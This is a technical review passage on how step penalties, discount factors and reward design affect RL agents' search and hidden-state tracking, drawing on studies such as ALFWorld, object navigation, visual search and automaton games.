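Chen and Chen varied what the agents read but not how they learned. They didn't compare agents that differed only in reward, discount factor or step limit, so their study can't show whether length pressure caused any of these habits.

The training settings do show what pressure there was, at least for GiGPO-7B. Feng and colleagues give a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure, subtract 0.1 for each invalid action, and end each attempt after 50 steps. There is no penalty for an ordinary step. The discount factor is 0.95, but it affects only part of the credit. GiGPO adds two advantages:

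A = A(episode) + A(step)

The episode advantage compares the undiscounted returns of eight attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. For the step advantage, the algorithm finds moments when the attempts reached the same state and compares the discounted rewards that followed each action. Suppose two attempts reach the same closed cabinet. In one, the agent opens it, finds nothing and succeeds 15 steps later. In the other, it moves on and succeeds 5 steps later. Both attempts have a return of 10, so they get the same episode advantage. But the discounted rewards are 10 × 0.95¹⁵ = 4.6 and 10 × 0.95⁵ = 7.7, so moving on gets the higher step advantage. A discount in the same position reduced the success of Ma and colleagues' AppWorld agents.

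The settings of the smaller agents are less certain, because they come from a different developer who used Feng and colleagues' software.

| Agent | Reward | Discount factor | Step limit in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO, 7 billion | 10 for success, −0.1 per invalid action | 0.95, in the step advantage only | 50 |
| PPO, 1.5 billion | Includes a penalty for invalid actions | Not documented | Not documented |
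| GRPO and GiGPO, 1.5 billion | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

The settings listed for GiGPO-7B come from Feng and colleagues' paper. The model's Hugging Face page, *GiGPO-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-ALFWorld*, gives the prompt but no reward settings. The penalty in the second row comes from Featherless' *ppo-qwen2.5-1.5b-alfworld-step10* (2026), which describes an early version of the PPO agent. The smaller agents may have the same settings as in the paper, since Feng and colleagues used one configuration for all their methods, but the paper doesn't state a discount factor for PPO.

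Pressure to finish in fewer steps could plausibly have shaped the search order. A discount rewards an agent for checking likely places first, as a designer would want. The 50-step limit probably matters most early in training. According to Featherless' *ppo-qwen2.5-1.5b-alfworld-step140* (2026), the untrained model averages 49.1 steps per attempt, so it nearly always runs out of time, while the trained PPO agent averages 27.6.

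Length pressure is a less plausible explanation for why agents ignore reported failures. Reading a reply takes no extra step, and acting on it saves steps. With silent failures, Patrol needs fewer than two extra steps if it checks the replies, and GiGPO-7B needs 7.4 because it doesn't. A discount would therefore favour checking in a training environment where actions sometimes failed. The untrained models also barely reacted to reported failures (0.01 and 0.07), so reinforcement learning seems to have left an existing habit in place. Ordinary ALFWorld gives agents little incentive to change that habit, because actions there don't fail at random.

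The GRPO agent is the only one that reacts noticeably to a reported failure (0.30), and it would have no discount under Feng and colleagues' settings. The lack of a discount may not explain the reaction, because the GRPO and GiGPO agents also differ in training algorithm and there is only one agent of each kind. The reaction didn't help much in full games, where silent failures reduced the GRPO agent's successes by 14% and the small GiGPO agent's by 15%.

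The game itself may be a more important cause. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents in one of four environments and tested them in the other three. ALFWorld gave the agent the least information to process at each step, and training on it carried over poorly to the other environments. When they added irrelevant details to the observations during training, agents did better in unfamiliar environments. This fits the idea that agents learn to read carefully only when training requires it. A 2021 text-game study, *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, found that an agent with a list of valid actions did just as well when its observations were scrambled into meaningless codes.

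Chen and Chen propose training a control agent on games with the same kinds of interference, to distinguish a failure to perceive from a lack of practice. Training such agents with discount factors of 1 and 0.95, and otherwise identical settings, would also test length pressure. An agent with an explicit length penalty is available, but Chen and Chen did not include it. Its model card, hosted by FriendliAI, reports 86.4% success on the seen games after 150 training steps and an average of 13 to 14 steps per attempt, but doesn't specify what the penalty applies to.

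## Tasks that require searching for something out of view

ALFWorld is easy to search because an agent can find almost everything by following a fixed route. In most tasks with hidden targets, the agent has to work out more for itself.

### What a search requires

Suppose a key is in one of ten identical drawers in 90% of attempts, and in none of them in the other 10%. An agent that only reacts to visible keys has nothing to react to until it happens to open the right drawer. A searching agent has to choose which drawer to open next, keep track of the ones it has opened, and decide when to stop. If the drawers are in several rooms, it also has to backtrack from dead ends through places it has already seen.

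Without length pressure, the order of the search doesn't matter, because any order that covers all the drawers finds the key equally often. A step penalty or a discount gives the agent a reason to start with the best places. Suppose cupboard A takes t_A steps to check and holds the key with probability p_A, and cupboard B takes t_B steps and holds it with probability p_B. Checking A first takes t_A + (1 − p_A)t_B steps on average, and checking B first takes t_B + (1 − p_B)t_A. A should therefore come first when

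p_A/t_A > p_B/t_B

A step penalty thus favours places that are likely, close or both.

Length pressure also affects when an agent should stop searching. Each empty drawer makes the next one more likely to hold the key, with the chance rising from 9% for the first drawer to 47% for the tenth. If finding the key earns a reward of 1 and the penalty for opening a drawer is below about 0.15, the best policy is to keep opening drawers until the key turns up or all ten are open. Above that quitting threshold, the best policy is to open none. Opening three drawers and then giving up is never best here, though it can be when some places are much likelier than others or when a look can miss the key. Even so, an agent that regularly gives up after a few failures is probably not just responding correctly to a step penalty.

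### Object navigation in simulated homes

In object navigation, an agent starts in an unfamiliar simulated home and has to find an object of a given kind, such as a chair, within 500 steps. It sees through a camera and has no map. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, trained agents on this task with three rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
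| Stopping at the target | 2.5 |
| Every step | −0.0001 |
| Step t, after v steps in the current part of the home | 0.25 × 0.995ᵗ / v |

The last of these is an exploration bonus. It divides the home into blocks 2.5 metres wide and gives the largest reward for entering a new one. The step penalty totals at most 0.05 over an episode, or 2% of the reward for success. The discount factor of 0.99 favors short episodes much more strongly, since it multiplies the reward for a success at step 300 by 0.05.

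The best agent trained with this reward and some extra prediction tasks found the target in 24.5% of test episodes, compared with 6.2% for an earlier agent rewarded for getting closer to a target. But when Ye and colleagues watched recordings of 300 episodes, they found agents circling inside a room or going back over the same ground. Some agents saw the target, walked up to it and continued past it, probably because there was still exploration bonus to collect. The agents had memory, but the researchers could recover almost no information from the network about how long an agent had spent in its current location.

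With a policy trained on the success reward alone, success fell from 30.8% to 26.6%, while SPL, which also accounts for path length, rose from 7.6% to 9.8%. The agents rarely walked past the target any more, and their most common failure was quitting early with no target in sight.

The agent could not have been quitting to avoid a step penalty, because the penalty had been removed. Ye and colleagues trace the problem to the agent's estimates of its future reward, which came close to zero in difficult episodes and sometimes fell below it by mistake, so stopping looked better than continuing. Discounting makes such mistakes more likely to matter because it brings the value of continuing closer to zero. If the target is 300 steps away and the agent has a 20% chance of finding it, continuing is worth about 0.025 (a reward of 2.5 × a 0.2 chance of success × a discount of 0.05). Ye and colleagues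 suggest a higher discount factor might help.

Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022), in *Habitat-Web*, took a different approach. They paid people to steer the virtual robot through a web browser, collected 80,000 searches, and trained agents to imitate them. The best of these agents succeeded in 35.4% of validation episodes, against 34.6% for the RL agent of Ye and colleagues, so the two were about equally successful. Their behaviour was different, as these percentages of episodes show:

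| Behaviour | People | Imitates people | Imitates shortest paths | RL agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeks into a room and steps back out | 13.8 | 19.6 | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Turns on the spot for a panoramic view | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sees at least 75% of the home | 52.1 | 55.3 | 10.1 | 49.0 |
| Walks straight to the target at the end | 23.6 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The difference in exhaustive search (seeing at least 75% of the home) is within the margin of error. The RL agent covered the home by walking through it rather than looking around. Ye and colleagues had already noticed that their agents never made panoramic turns, and they blame the exploration bonus, which rewards entering a block but not seeing into one. That seems right, because peeking from a doorway is quicker than walking through the whole room, so pressure toward shorter trajectories should by itself encourage peeking.

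The agent that imitated shortest paths is more worrying for anyone who wants to reward speed. Ramrakhya and colleagues computed 114,000 direct routes to known targets. These averaged 67 steps, while the human searches averaged 243. An agent trained on the direct routes succeeded in 4.4% of episodes, and one trained on 35,000 human searches, with about the same total number of steps, succeeded in 31.6%. The direct routes, which SPL measures agents against, are all successful and as short as possible, but they contain no searching.

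Picking up an object and putting it somewhere else requires two searches, and the RL agent never completed this task in 100 million steps. It soon learned to pick up the object if it came across it, but then failed to search for the destination. Its reward was 5.5 for success, 2 for a successful grab or release, and 1.5 for first seeing the object. It lost 0.0001 per step and 3.5 for dropping the object far from its destination. It also earned an exploration bonus until it saw the object, and a reward for efficient navigation after that. An agent trained to imitate 9,500 human demonstrations succeeded 17.5% of the time in the same homes with new starting positions.

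This behavior looks like the heuristic of reacting to visible objects. But the step penalty is unlikely to have caused it, because it could reduce the total reward by at most 0.15 over the 1,500 steps allowed. A better explanation may be that the exploration bonus ended before the second search began.

### Searches that stop too soon

Early stopping is also common in recent models. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search*, Sarch, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about small details in large pictures, such as the colour of one person's shoes in a crowd. The model first sees the whole picture, with the details blurred, and can then zoom in on up to ten regions before it answers.

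The reward combined four scores: accuracy (weight 0.8), correct formatting (0.2), a penalty for repeated or badly chosen zooms (0.2), and a penalty for using more than one zoom (0.15). The last penalty added mild pressure to keep trajectories short. It applied only to correct answers, and only if at least two of the eight attempts at a question were correct.

Ten steps of training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the hardest test questions from 42.5% to 53.8%, but after 200 steps accuracy was 50.0%. Early in training, all eight attempts failed on 38% of the questions, so those questions gave the model no signal about accuracy. In about three quarters of the failures, the model had given up or answered before it had enough evidence.

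The length penalty probably did not teach the model to stop prematurely, because it already did so before training. A second model, used as a judge, found premature stopping in 29.2% of the original model's attempts and 23.8% after ordinary RL. The penalty also had no effect on questions where every attempt failed. However, Sarch and colleagues did not train a model without the penalty, so the penalty could have slowed the improvement by favouring quick answers on easier questions.

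Their remedy was to make the model keep searching after a wrong answer during training. The software deleted the answer, kept the record of earlier zooms, added a sentence about looking somewhere else, and forced another zoom. This continued until the model was right or ran out of turns. The model also learned from its deleted answers, as examples of what to avoid, and practised judging whether an answer was good enough, which is how it decides when to stop once the software no longer intervenes.

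| Training | Accuracy on the hardest questions |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5% |
| Ordinary RL | 50.0% |
| Ordinary RL, forced to use all its zooms in the test | 52.8% |
| RL that ignores attempts that run out of turns | 56.6% |
| RL with extra fresh attempts at unsolved questions | 59.4% |
| RL with forced continuation | 66.0% |

Searching longer at test time barely helped a model that hadn't learned how to use the extra searching. Starting new attempts helped more, but each one began without a record of where earlier attempts had looked. Continuing from that record worked best. On the hardest questions, most of the gain remained without the deleted answers (65.1%) or without the practice in judging answers (64.2%).

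The persistent model also wasted more actions. It returned to a region without finding anything new in 63.2% of attempts, compared with 1.9% after ordinary RL, and repeated a failed action in 45.2%, compared with 1.6%. Some pressure to keep trajectories short would make sense for this model, but the penalties for extra and repeated zooms were evidently too weak to provide it.

Robots have similar trouble. In *RoboQuest*, Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026) had six frontier models steer a simulated robot arm on wheels through ten kitchen tasks that require looking for something or testing how it works. The best model succeeded in 24% of episodes. In Search Room, where the robot has to find several objects in closed cupboards and drawers, the six models together solved 4 of 300 episodes. They solved none when the kitchen was dark and the robot had to carry a lamp.

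Four of the tasks have versions that differ in what the robot can see at the start. Averaged over three of the models, success was 19.7% with everything in view, 9.7% with something out of view, and 12.0% with something under a cover. The additional failures all came from the robot never obtaining the information it needed, not from it becoming clumsier.

In 23% to 25% of all failures, an object stayed inside a container or under a cover that the robot never opened. In most of these cases, the hiding place had been in view at least five times. Hiding places that never came into view account for only 1% to 3% of failures. The three models could usually open drawers when they tried, succeeding with 75% to 90% of the relevant compartments they attempted.

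The idea that agents react to visible targets and neglect hidden ones is too simple an account of these models, though it fits the evidence so far. In another 15% to 22% of failures, the target, or a token needed to unlock it, was in view and the robot never acted on it. An agent that grabbed every visible target would have done better in those cases. Some involved an object that the robot had dropped and left on the counter. Others may have been failures of recognition, since Liu and colleagues count an object as seen if it appears in any camera image.

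These failures are also hard to attribute to length pressure. The models were not trained on these tasks, and the rewards used in their earlier training are unknown. Each episode had a limit of 200 decisions, and the model could see how many were left. But a scripted search took a median of 66 decisions in the room task and 122 in the dark, so a competent agent had enough time. Claude Opus 5.5 chose to stop in 49% of episodes, typically with 24 decisions left, and had not finished the task in any of them. GPT-6 Astra usually pressed the button to submit its work, and was right 27% of the time. The limit may explain why the models gave up at the end, but not why they had opened so few drawers by then.

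Liu and colleagues also tested a policy without memory, trained on 5,000 successful demonstrations that included searching and testing. It succeeded in one of 500 episodes. The kitchens were new to it and small mistakes accumulated, so lack of memory isn't the only possible reason for the failures, but the policy often got stuck repeating the same actions.

### Charging for repetition instead of length

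A designer can discourage waste without penalizing every step. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, an ALFWorld agent loses one fortieth of the success reward each time an observation repeats within an episode. The agent can therefore open ten different cabinets without penalty, but it loses nine fortieths of the reward if it opens the same one ten times.

The penalty also covers failed commands, because the game gives the same reply to all of them. The first failure is free and every later one costs the agent, whichever command it was. Agents trained with and without the penalty for 100 steps behaved as follows in 128 games set in new rooms:

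| Measure | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeated an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Moves to a place already visited | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Different places visited per game | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Games in which the agent saw the target | 64.8% | 85.9% |

During training, the agent first repeated itself less, and it pulled ahead in success only after about 50 steps. This order is consistent with wider searches producing the extra successes. The penalty also gives an agent that fails after searching ten new places a higher score than one that fails after walking back and forth between two, whereas an ordinary step penalty treats them the same if they take equally long.

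After 300 training steps, the agent solved 94.5% of the games in new rooms, compared with 82.8% for an agent trained with GiGPO, the method from the earlier ALFWorld comparison. The two agents differed in training algorithm as well as in the penalty, and the comparison includes only one trained agent of each kind.

The idea suits ALFWorld because an agent there can go directly from one place to any other. In the mug house, however, an agent that leaves an empty bedroom must go back through the kitchen, which looks the same as before. The agent would be penalized for backtracking even though it is the right move. The penalty is one fortieth of the reward, so backtracking is still worthwhile.

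### When a discount teaches a better search

In some search tasks, though, length pressure helps. The simplest is guessing a secret number, where the agent learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. In *GEM* (2025), which presents a collection of training environments for language-model agents, a lower γ pushed the agent towards binary search, halving the remaining range with each guess.

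It is easy to see why. For a number from 1 to 100, an agent that counts upwards needs 50.5 guesses on average, and one that halves the range needs 5.8. Both always succeed if there is no limit, so the average returns are:

| Discount factor | Counting upwards | Halving the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.78 |

With γ = 1, the agent has no incentive to learn binary search. A discount creates one, and the agent cannot avoid the search by guessing carelessly, because a single guess is right only one time in a hundred. The fastest way to finish is to gather information well. *IterResearch* (2025), a method for training web research agents, also discounts the final reward to encourage efficient exploration.

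Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a more general result in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*. They study a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, as an agent searching a hidden tree. Each node either has k children or is a leaf, and one leaf is the goal. The agent starts at the root. At each step it sees which node it is at and whether that node is a branching point, a wrong leaf or the goal. It can then move down to any child or back up to the parent. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. The episode ends in failure if the agent makes an impossible move or repeats a move at the same node.

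Depth-first search solves this task. The agent goes down until it reaches a leaf. If the leaf is wrong, it goes back up to the nearest node with an untried child. Yang and colleagues show how two attention heads can implement this search. An attention head is a component that computes a weighted average over the earlier steps of the trajectory.

1. The first head gives weight to earlier steps taken from the current node and retrieves the moves made there. The network lowers the scores of those moves.
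2. The second head retrieves the label of the current node. At a wrong leaf, the network raises the score of going up. At a branching point, it lowers that score and slightly raises the scores of going down.
3. The network adds the two sets of scores and turns them into probabilities, so that the move with the highest score is by far the likeliest.

In this example, which follows their construction but uses made-up numbers, each node has three children. At a branching point, the second head contributes −6 to going up and +2 to going down. At a wrong leaf, it contributes +6 to going up and −2 to going down. Because a head computes an average, the first head's contribution of −60 is divided equally among the moves already tried.

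| Situation | Down to an untried child | Down to a tried child | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No child tried | 2 | none | −6 |
| One child tried | 2 | −58 | −6 |
| All three tried | none | −18 | −6 |
| Wrong leaf | none | none | 6 |

The agent prefers an untried child if there is one. Otherwise it goes up, even though the second head still counts against going up. Because backtracking results from the record of what it has tried, the agent needs no separate rule for noticing that a branch is exhausted.

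More surprisingly, training finds this solution. Yang and colleagues prove this for a policy-gradient method that starts with all its parameters at zero and uses only the outcome reward. Training begins with trees of depth 1, which consist of a root and its leaves. There the agent learns to leave wrong leaves and not to repeat itself, but it never has to leave a branching point below the root. In deeper trees, it therefore tends to get stuck in the first branch it enters, which on a tree of depth 2 contains the goal one time in k. Further training on trees of depth 2 fixes this, and the agent then almost always succeeds on deeper trees it has never seen, up to a maximum depth fixed in advance.

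The proof assumes γ = 1, equally likely branches, a simplified network and training in two planned stages. So an agent can learn to search from the outcome alone, without a discount or a step penalty. But the rule against repeated moves partly replaces the length pressure used in other tasks, because an agent that forgets where it has been loses all its reward and can't wander until it succeeds by chance. In an ordinary house, where pacing back and forth carries no penalty, the agent would have less incentive to keep a record of where it has been.

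A discount then improves the order of the search if some branches are more likely than others to lead to the goal. In that case, the policy that is fastest on average is depth-first search that tries each node's children from most to least likely. Yang and colleagues prove that this policy maximises the discounted return when γ is below 1 but close enough to it. With γ = 1, it earns the same return as every other policy that always finds the goal. If all branches are equally likely, these policies all take the same number of steps on average, so a discount gives no reason to prefer one of them.

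The paper does not prove that training finds this ordering, but training did find it in the paper's experiment. The trees had three branches at each node, each 90% as likely as the one before, and γ was 0.9. The transformer learned to search the more likely branches first and still succeeded on trees deeper than those in training.

### How much pressure a search can take

The condition that γ must be close to 1 is not just a technicality. Suppose the three branches at each node have probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05, and the tree has two levels. The agent has gone down the first branch and found its first two leaves wrong. The third leaf is two moves away and has a 7% chance of being the goal. The agent can check it or go straight to the second branch, but it can't return later, because the rules end the episode if it repeats a move. The expected returns from this point are:

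| Discount factor | Check the third leaf first | Skip it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

At γ = 0.99, the best policy searches the whole branch in a sensible order. At γ = 0.9, it never visits the unlikely leaf, which lets it reach the more likely ones two moves sooner. The same kind of pressure that produces a sensible search order can therefore also make the search incomplete. This didn't happen in the experiment with γ = 0.9 because its branches were almost equally likely, so no leaf in the training trees was unlikely enough to be worth skipping.

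As with tool calls, a step penalty discourages an extra look unless the look raises the chance of success by more than the penalty. In a study of visual retrieval, a penalty of 0.02 per action reduced unnecessary actions, while a penalty of 0.05 lowered success. This would be expected if many of the useful looks each added between 2 and 5 percentage points. A designer could estimate how much looks help before training by letting the current agent take extra ones and measuring the effect of each. The average over all tasks may be misleading because a look that is useless when the target is in plain view may be essential when it isn't.

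Neither kind of pressure can improve a search that never succeeds. In the number game, even a bad strategy finds the answer, but on many of Sarch and colleagues' questions, all eight attempts failed.

Once some attempts succeed, a length term can reward luck. All the attempts in a GRPO group have the target in the same place. If the mug is in the study, an attempt that goes straight there takes 4 steps and one that checks the bedroom first takes 6, so the length term favours the first, although the agent could not have known where the mug was in either attempt. Over many tasks this luck averages out, and the agent learns to prefer the rooms where mugs usually are. With few training tasks it may not average out, and the length term may then reward the agent for memorising where the mug was in those particular houses, much as training on shortest paths does.

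Teaching the agent to search first and rewarding speed afterwards does not necessarily help either. Ye and colleagues trained agents with an exploration bonus for 100 million camera frames, then switched to the success reward for another 25 million. The discount factor was 0.99 throughout, but the bonus had given the agents rewards along the way. After the switch, the agents covered less ground in both successful and failed episodes, and their performance fell most on distant targets.

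## Tasks that require remembering a hidden state

An agent that searches has to remember where it has looked. Other tasks require state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of a fact that the agent never sees and that can change at any step. An example is tracking whether someone has flipped a switch an even or an odd number of times when the lamp it controls is in another room.

### Recent context and running counts

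An automaton is a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. Two automata can make very different demands on memory even when both have two states and read strings of 0s and 1s. For example, the state of a last-symbol machine is the symbol it has just read, while the state of a parity machine is whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s so far.

| String | Last-symbol machine | Parity machine |
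|---|---|---|
| 0110 | 0 | Even |
| 1110 | 0 | Odd |

The two strings end in the same three symbols. An agent that sees only those three can determine the state of the last-symbol machine but can only guess the parity. A longer window does not help, because one more 1 just before it would reverse the parity. The agent can track parity with a single bit of memory if it flips that bit at every 1.

In the last-symbol machine, reading a 0 leads to the same state whatever came before, so older symbols stop mattering. In the parity machine, a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 swaps the two states, so no symbol takes two different states to the same one. An automaton with this property is called a permutation automaton.

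### Steering a machine the agent cannot see

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, turned automata into games. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability one half, and otherwise the software picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it is its turn, and how many steps are left, but not the automaton's state. It earns 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. In the parity game, the accepting state is "even".

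Because the rules are known, the best possible score can be calculated exactly by working backwards from the end:

V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · averageₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

V(q, r) is the best chance of success from state q with r steps left, c is the probability that the agent chooses the symbol, and δ(q, a) is the state that follows q after symbol a. With no steps left, V is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other state.

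In the parity game, an agent that controls the last step and knows the parity can always make the count even. If the software controls the last step, the count is even half the time. The best score is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play scores 0.5, or 67% of the best score. The best and random scores are the same in the last-symbol game when 0 is the accepting state, so the agent has as much influence over the result in both games but must remember different things.

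To find out whether an agent tracks the state, Allchin used a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict the true state from a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. Recovery measures how much better the probe does than always guessing the most common state:

recovery = (probe accuracy − guessing accuracy) / (1 − guessing accuracy)

If guessing is right 40% of the time and the probe 70%, recovery is 0.5.

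The agents used a GRU, a type of recurrent network that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. When Allchin trained the same kind of network on labelled examples to predict the state, it was right every time, even on strings four times as long as those in training. Low recovery in a GRU trained by reward is therefore a result of the training, not of the network's size.

### Not knowing the state and not using it

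An agent has a perception gap if its network could hold the state but the probe can't recover it. It has a planning gap if the probe recovers the state but the agent still chooses badly.

In a game where the string had to end in 1000, the probe was 62 percentage points more accurate than guessing, but the agent earned only 41% of the best score. In a game based on the check digit of product barcodes, the probe was 3 points more accurate than guessing, and the agent earned 18%. The first agent needs to learn what to do with the state and the second needs to learn the state itself, but the scores alone don't show this difference. An agent that carries on after a failed action, as the trained ALFWorld agents do, could have either problem.

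The probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether an agent uses it, Allchin edited the network's internal numbers to represent a different state and checked whether the chosen action changed to match. In a game where the string had to end in 101, the action changed to match in up to 47% of cases for some agents, but for others it did so no more often than after a random edit of the same size.

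### Which machines agents fail to track

Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and used PPO to train five agents on each. An automaton counted as a perception gap if the agents' average recovery of the hidden state was below 0.5. It counted as solved if average recovery was at least 0.5 and the agents earned at least 85% of the best score.

| Type | Automata | Perception gap | Planning gap | Solved |
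|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The pattern held under several changes to the test. A more flexible probe still failed on 103 of the 106 automata with perception gaps. For recovery thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, permutation automata still made up 78% to 90% of the automata with perception gaps.

Agents rarely earned high reward without remembering the hidden state. They earned at least 85% of the best score in only 2 of the 106 perception gaps, and the median was 48%. Most of these agents were doing badly rather than using a shortcut around the hidden state, and a designer who knew the best possible score could see this from the reward.

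Allchin deliberately included many automata of a kind that makes up about 1% of suitable random ones, so the figure of 86 out of 103 does not estimate how often agents fail in practice. Allchin also extracted automata from seven records of real processes, including procurement, hospital care, loan applications and traffic fines. None was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all seven. Five had two states and only required the agent to reach the right one and stay there. The other two depended on the last few symbols. These automata are simplified versions of the processes, so the full workflows may require more memory.

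### Why random later steps hide an early action

In the parity game, if the software picks a symbol at random after the agent has chosen one, even and odd become equally likely, whatever the agent chose. If the agent's later choices don't respond to what has happened, as in an untrained agent, an early choice affects the reward only when the agent controls every later step. With ten steps left, the chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

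In other permutation automata, the effect fades more slowly. Allchin proves an upper limit on the average credit that reaches an early action. The limit is proportional to

(c + (1 − c)σ)ˢ

where s is the number of later steps and σ measures how much of the difference between states can survive one random symbol. For parity, σ is 0. For an automaton that reads the string as a binary number and tracks its remainder after division by 5, σ is about 0.81. With c = 0.5, the limit then shrinks by about 10% per step, to 37% after 10 steps and 5% after 30. By contrast, in a workflow where a wrong step leads to permanent rejection, an early mistake still decides the result at the end.

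In all these cases, the automaton's state still depends on the early action, but the reward hardly does. The last action clearly affects the reward, but choosing it well requires knowing the parity of everything before it, which an untrained network has not learned to compute. Learning can still start, because feedback on late actions also adjusts the part of the network that processes early symbols. The proof stops applying once the agent reacts to new symbols, so it may explain the failures but does not show that they are inevitable.

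The software sets the length of each episode, from 4 to 32 steps in training, and the agent can't end it early, so this argument doesn't depend on length pressure.

### Discounted and undiscounted credit

That fixed length also makes the games useful for studying discounts, because a discount can't encourage the agent to finish sooner but still gives early actions less credit than late ones. With the γ of 0.99 in Allchin's settings, the final reward counts 73% as much for the first action of a 32-step episode as for the last.

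Allchin compared training with and without the discount under two algorithms, PPO and the weaker A2C. A2C is REINFORCE with an estimate of V subtracted from the return. The table gives the share of the best score, averaged over five runs, with 95% intervals. The second game tracks the remainder after division by 3.

| Algorithm | Credit | Parity | Remainder by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Undiscounted | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |
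| A2C | Discounted | 0.65 ± 0.07 | 0.66 ± 0.18 |
| PPO | Undiscounted | 0.79 ± 0.14 | 0.96 ± 0.08 |
| PPO | Discounted | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.80 ± 0.18 |

On the remainder game, A2C did better on average with the discount, and PPO did better without it. The probe results differed in the same directions. But the intervals overlap in both comparisons, and on parity the discount made almost no difference to the score. Five runs are too few to say whether discounting helps or harms state tracking. In another experiment, discounted PPO reached 0.94 on the remainder game with twice as many attempts per update, so more training seems to have overcome any harm from the discount.

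Allchin's experiments also help interpret the AppWorld results of Ma and colleagues, in which a discount clearly lowered success. Ma's agents could finish early, so the discount favoured short attempts as well as shifting credit towards later actions. For Allchin's agents, the discount only shifted credit, and its effect was much less clear.

### Charging for exploration in a memory task

A penalty on actions can do more damage. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode. The agent therefore has to find the path by stepping off it and remember which steps were safe. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 128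 steps, and in one version it lost 1/128 for each step off the path.

The table gives success rates for five kinds of memory network and for an agent without memory. In the last column, the agents also received a bonus for unfamiliar observations.

| Network | No cost | Cost | Cost and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 14% | 0% | 17% |
| LSTM | 14% | 0% | 17% |
| Mamba-2 | 20% | 0% | 31% |
| RetNet | 16% | 0% | 55% |
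| GatedDeltaNet | 17% | 0% | 58% |
| No memory | 6% | 0% | 0% |

With the penalty and no bonus, the agents learned to stay on known safe squares until time ran out. This was not the best policy, since the GatedDeltaNet agent with the bonus fell about seven times per episode and lost only about 0.05, far less than its successes earned. But an agent that has never reached the goal learns only that exploring reduces its reward.

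An ordinary step penalty might have had a different result. The agents in this experiment could wait without penalty, so their episodes became as long as possible, whereas a step penalty would also have penalized waiting. The experiment therefore shows the danger of penalizing exploration, which a step penalty also does, but not the overall effect of penalizing episode length.

In a second task, the agent had to see an object near the start, walk down a corridor and turn towards the matching object. A small penalty per move caused no collapse. The GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents succeeded about half the time with or without it, as they would by guessing which way to turn. Malegaonkar and colleagues explain this by saying the task has no equivalent of the safe squares that carried no penalty, though one of its actions also carried none. A simpler explanation may be that guessing succeeds often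 enough for agents to soon learn that walking to the junction is worth the penalty. With a bonus for unfamiliar observations, all three kinds of agent succeeded 86% to 98% of the time, even with the penalty.

### Whether memory benchmarks require memory

Researchers often judge an agent's memory by its score on partially observable tasks. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) warn that the lack of an agreed test leads to mistaken conclusions about what agents can remember.

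A memory network may outperform a memoryless one for reasons unrelated to memory. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, examined a popular set of simulated walking tasks that hide either the positions or the speeds of the robot's joints. Recurrent agents with half the information often outperformed memoryless agents with all of it, so a higher score on these tasks doesn't have to come from recovering the missing information. Tao and colleagues recommend "memory-improvable" tasks, in which giving an otherwise similar agent more information about the state raises its score. In Battleship, for example, they compare an agent that sees only whether its last shot hit with one that sees a record of all its shots. If a memory network that sees only the last result closes part of the gap in score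 between them, it is probably remembering its shots.

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built fully and partially observable versions of the same games and defined two measures:

observability gap = score with memory, everything visible − score with memory, part hidden

memory bias = score with memory, everything visible − score without memory, everything visible

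Suppose an agent with memory scores 0.8 when everything is visible and 0.6 when part is hidden, and an agent without memory scores 0.9 when everything is visible. Hiding information lowers the score of the agent with memory by 0.2, and using a memory network lowers it by 0.1 even when nothing is hidden. In experiments, the second drop differed between memory networks, so ranking them by score alone mixes the two effects. Agents' value estimates also depended on old observations even when the current screen showed everything they needed. An agent with memory can thus rely on irrelevant history, much as an agent without memory can rely on an irrelevant object in view.

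*Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* instead varies how much an agent must remember while keeping the decision problem the same. The 2025 paper notes that a drop in score on other artificial tasks can't be attributed to memory alone. On some benchmarks, scores also depend on speed. The corridor task in Malegaonkar and colleagues' study normally gives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T for succeeding at step t, where T is the maximum number of steps, so a slow agent with perfect memory scores less than a quick one. They replaced this with a flat reward of 1.

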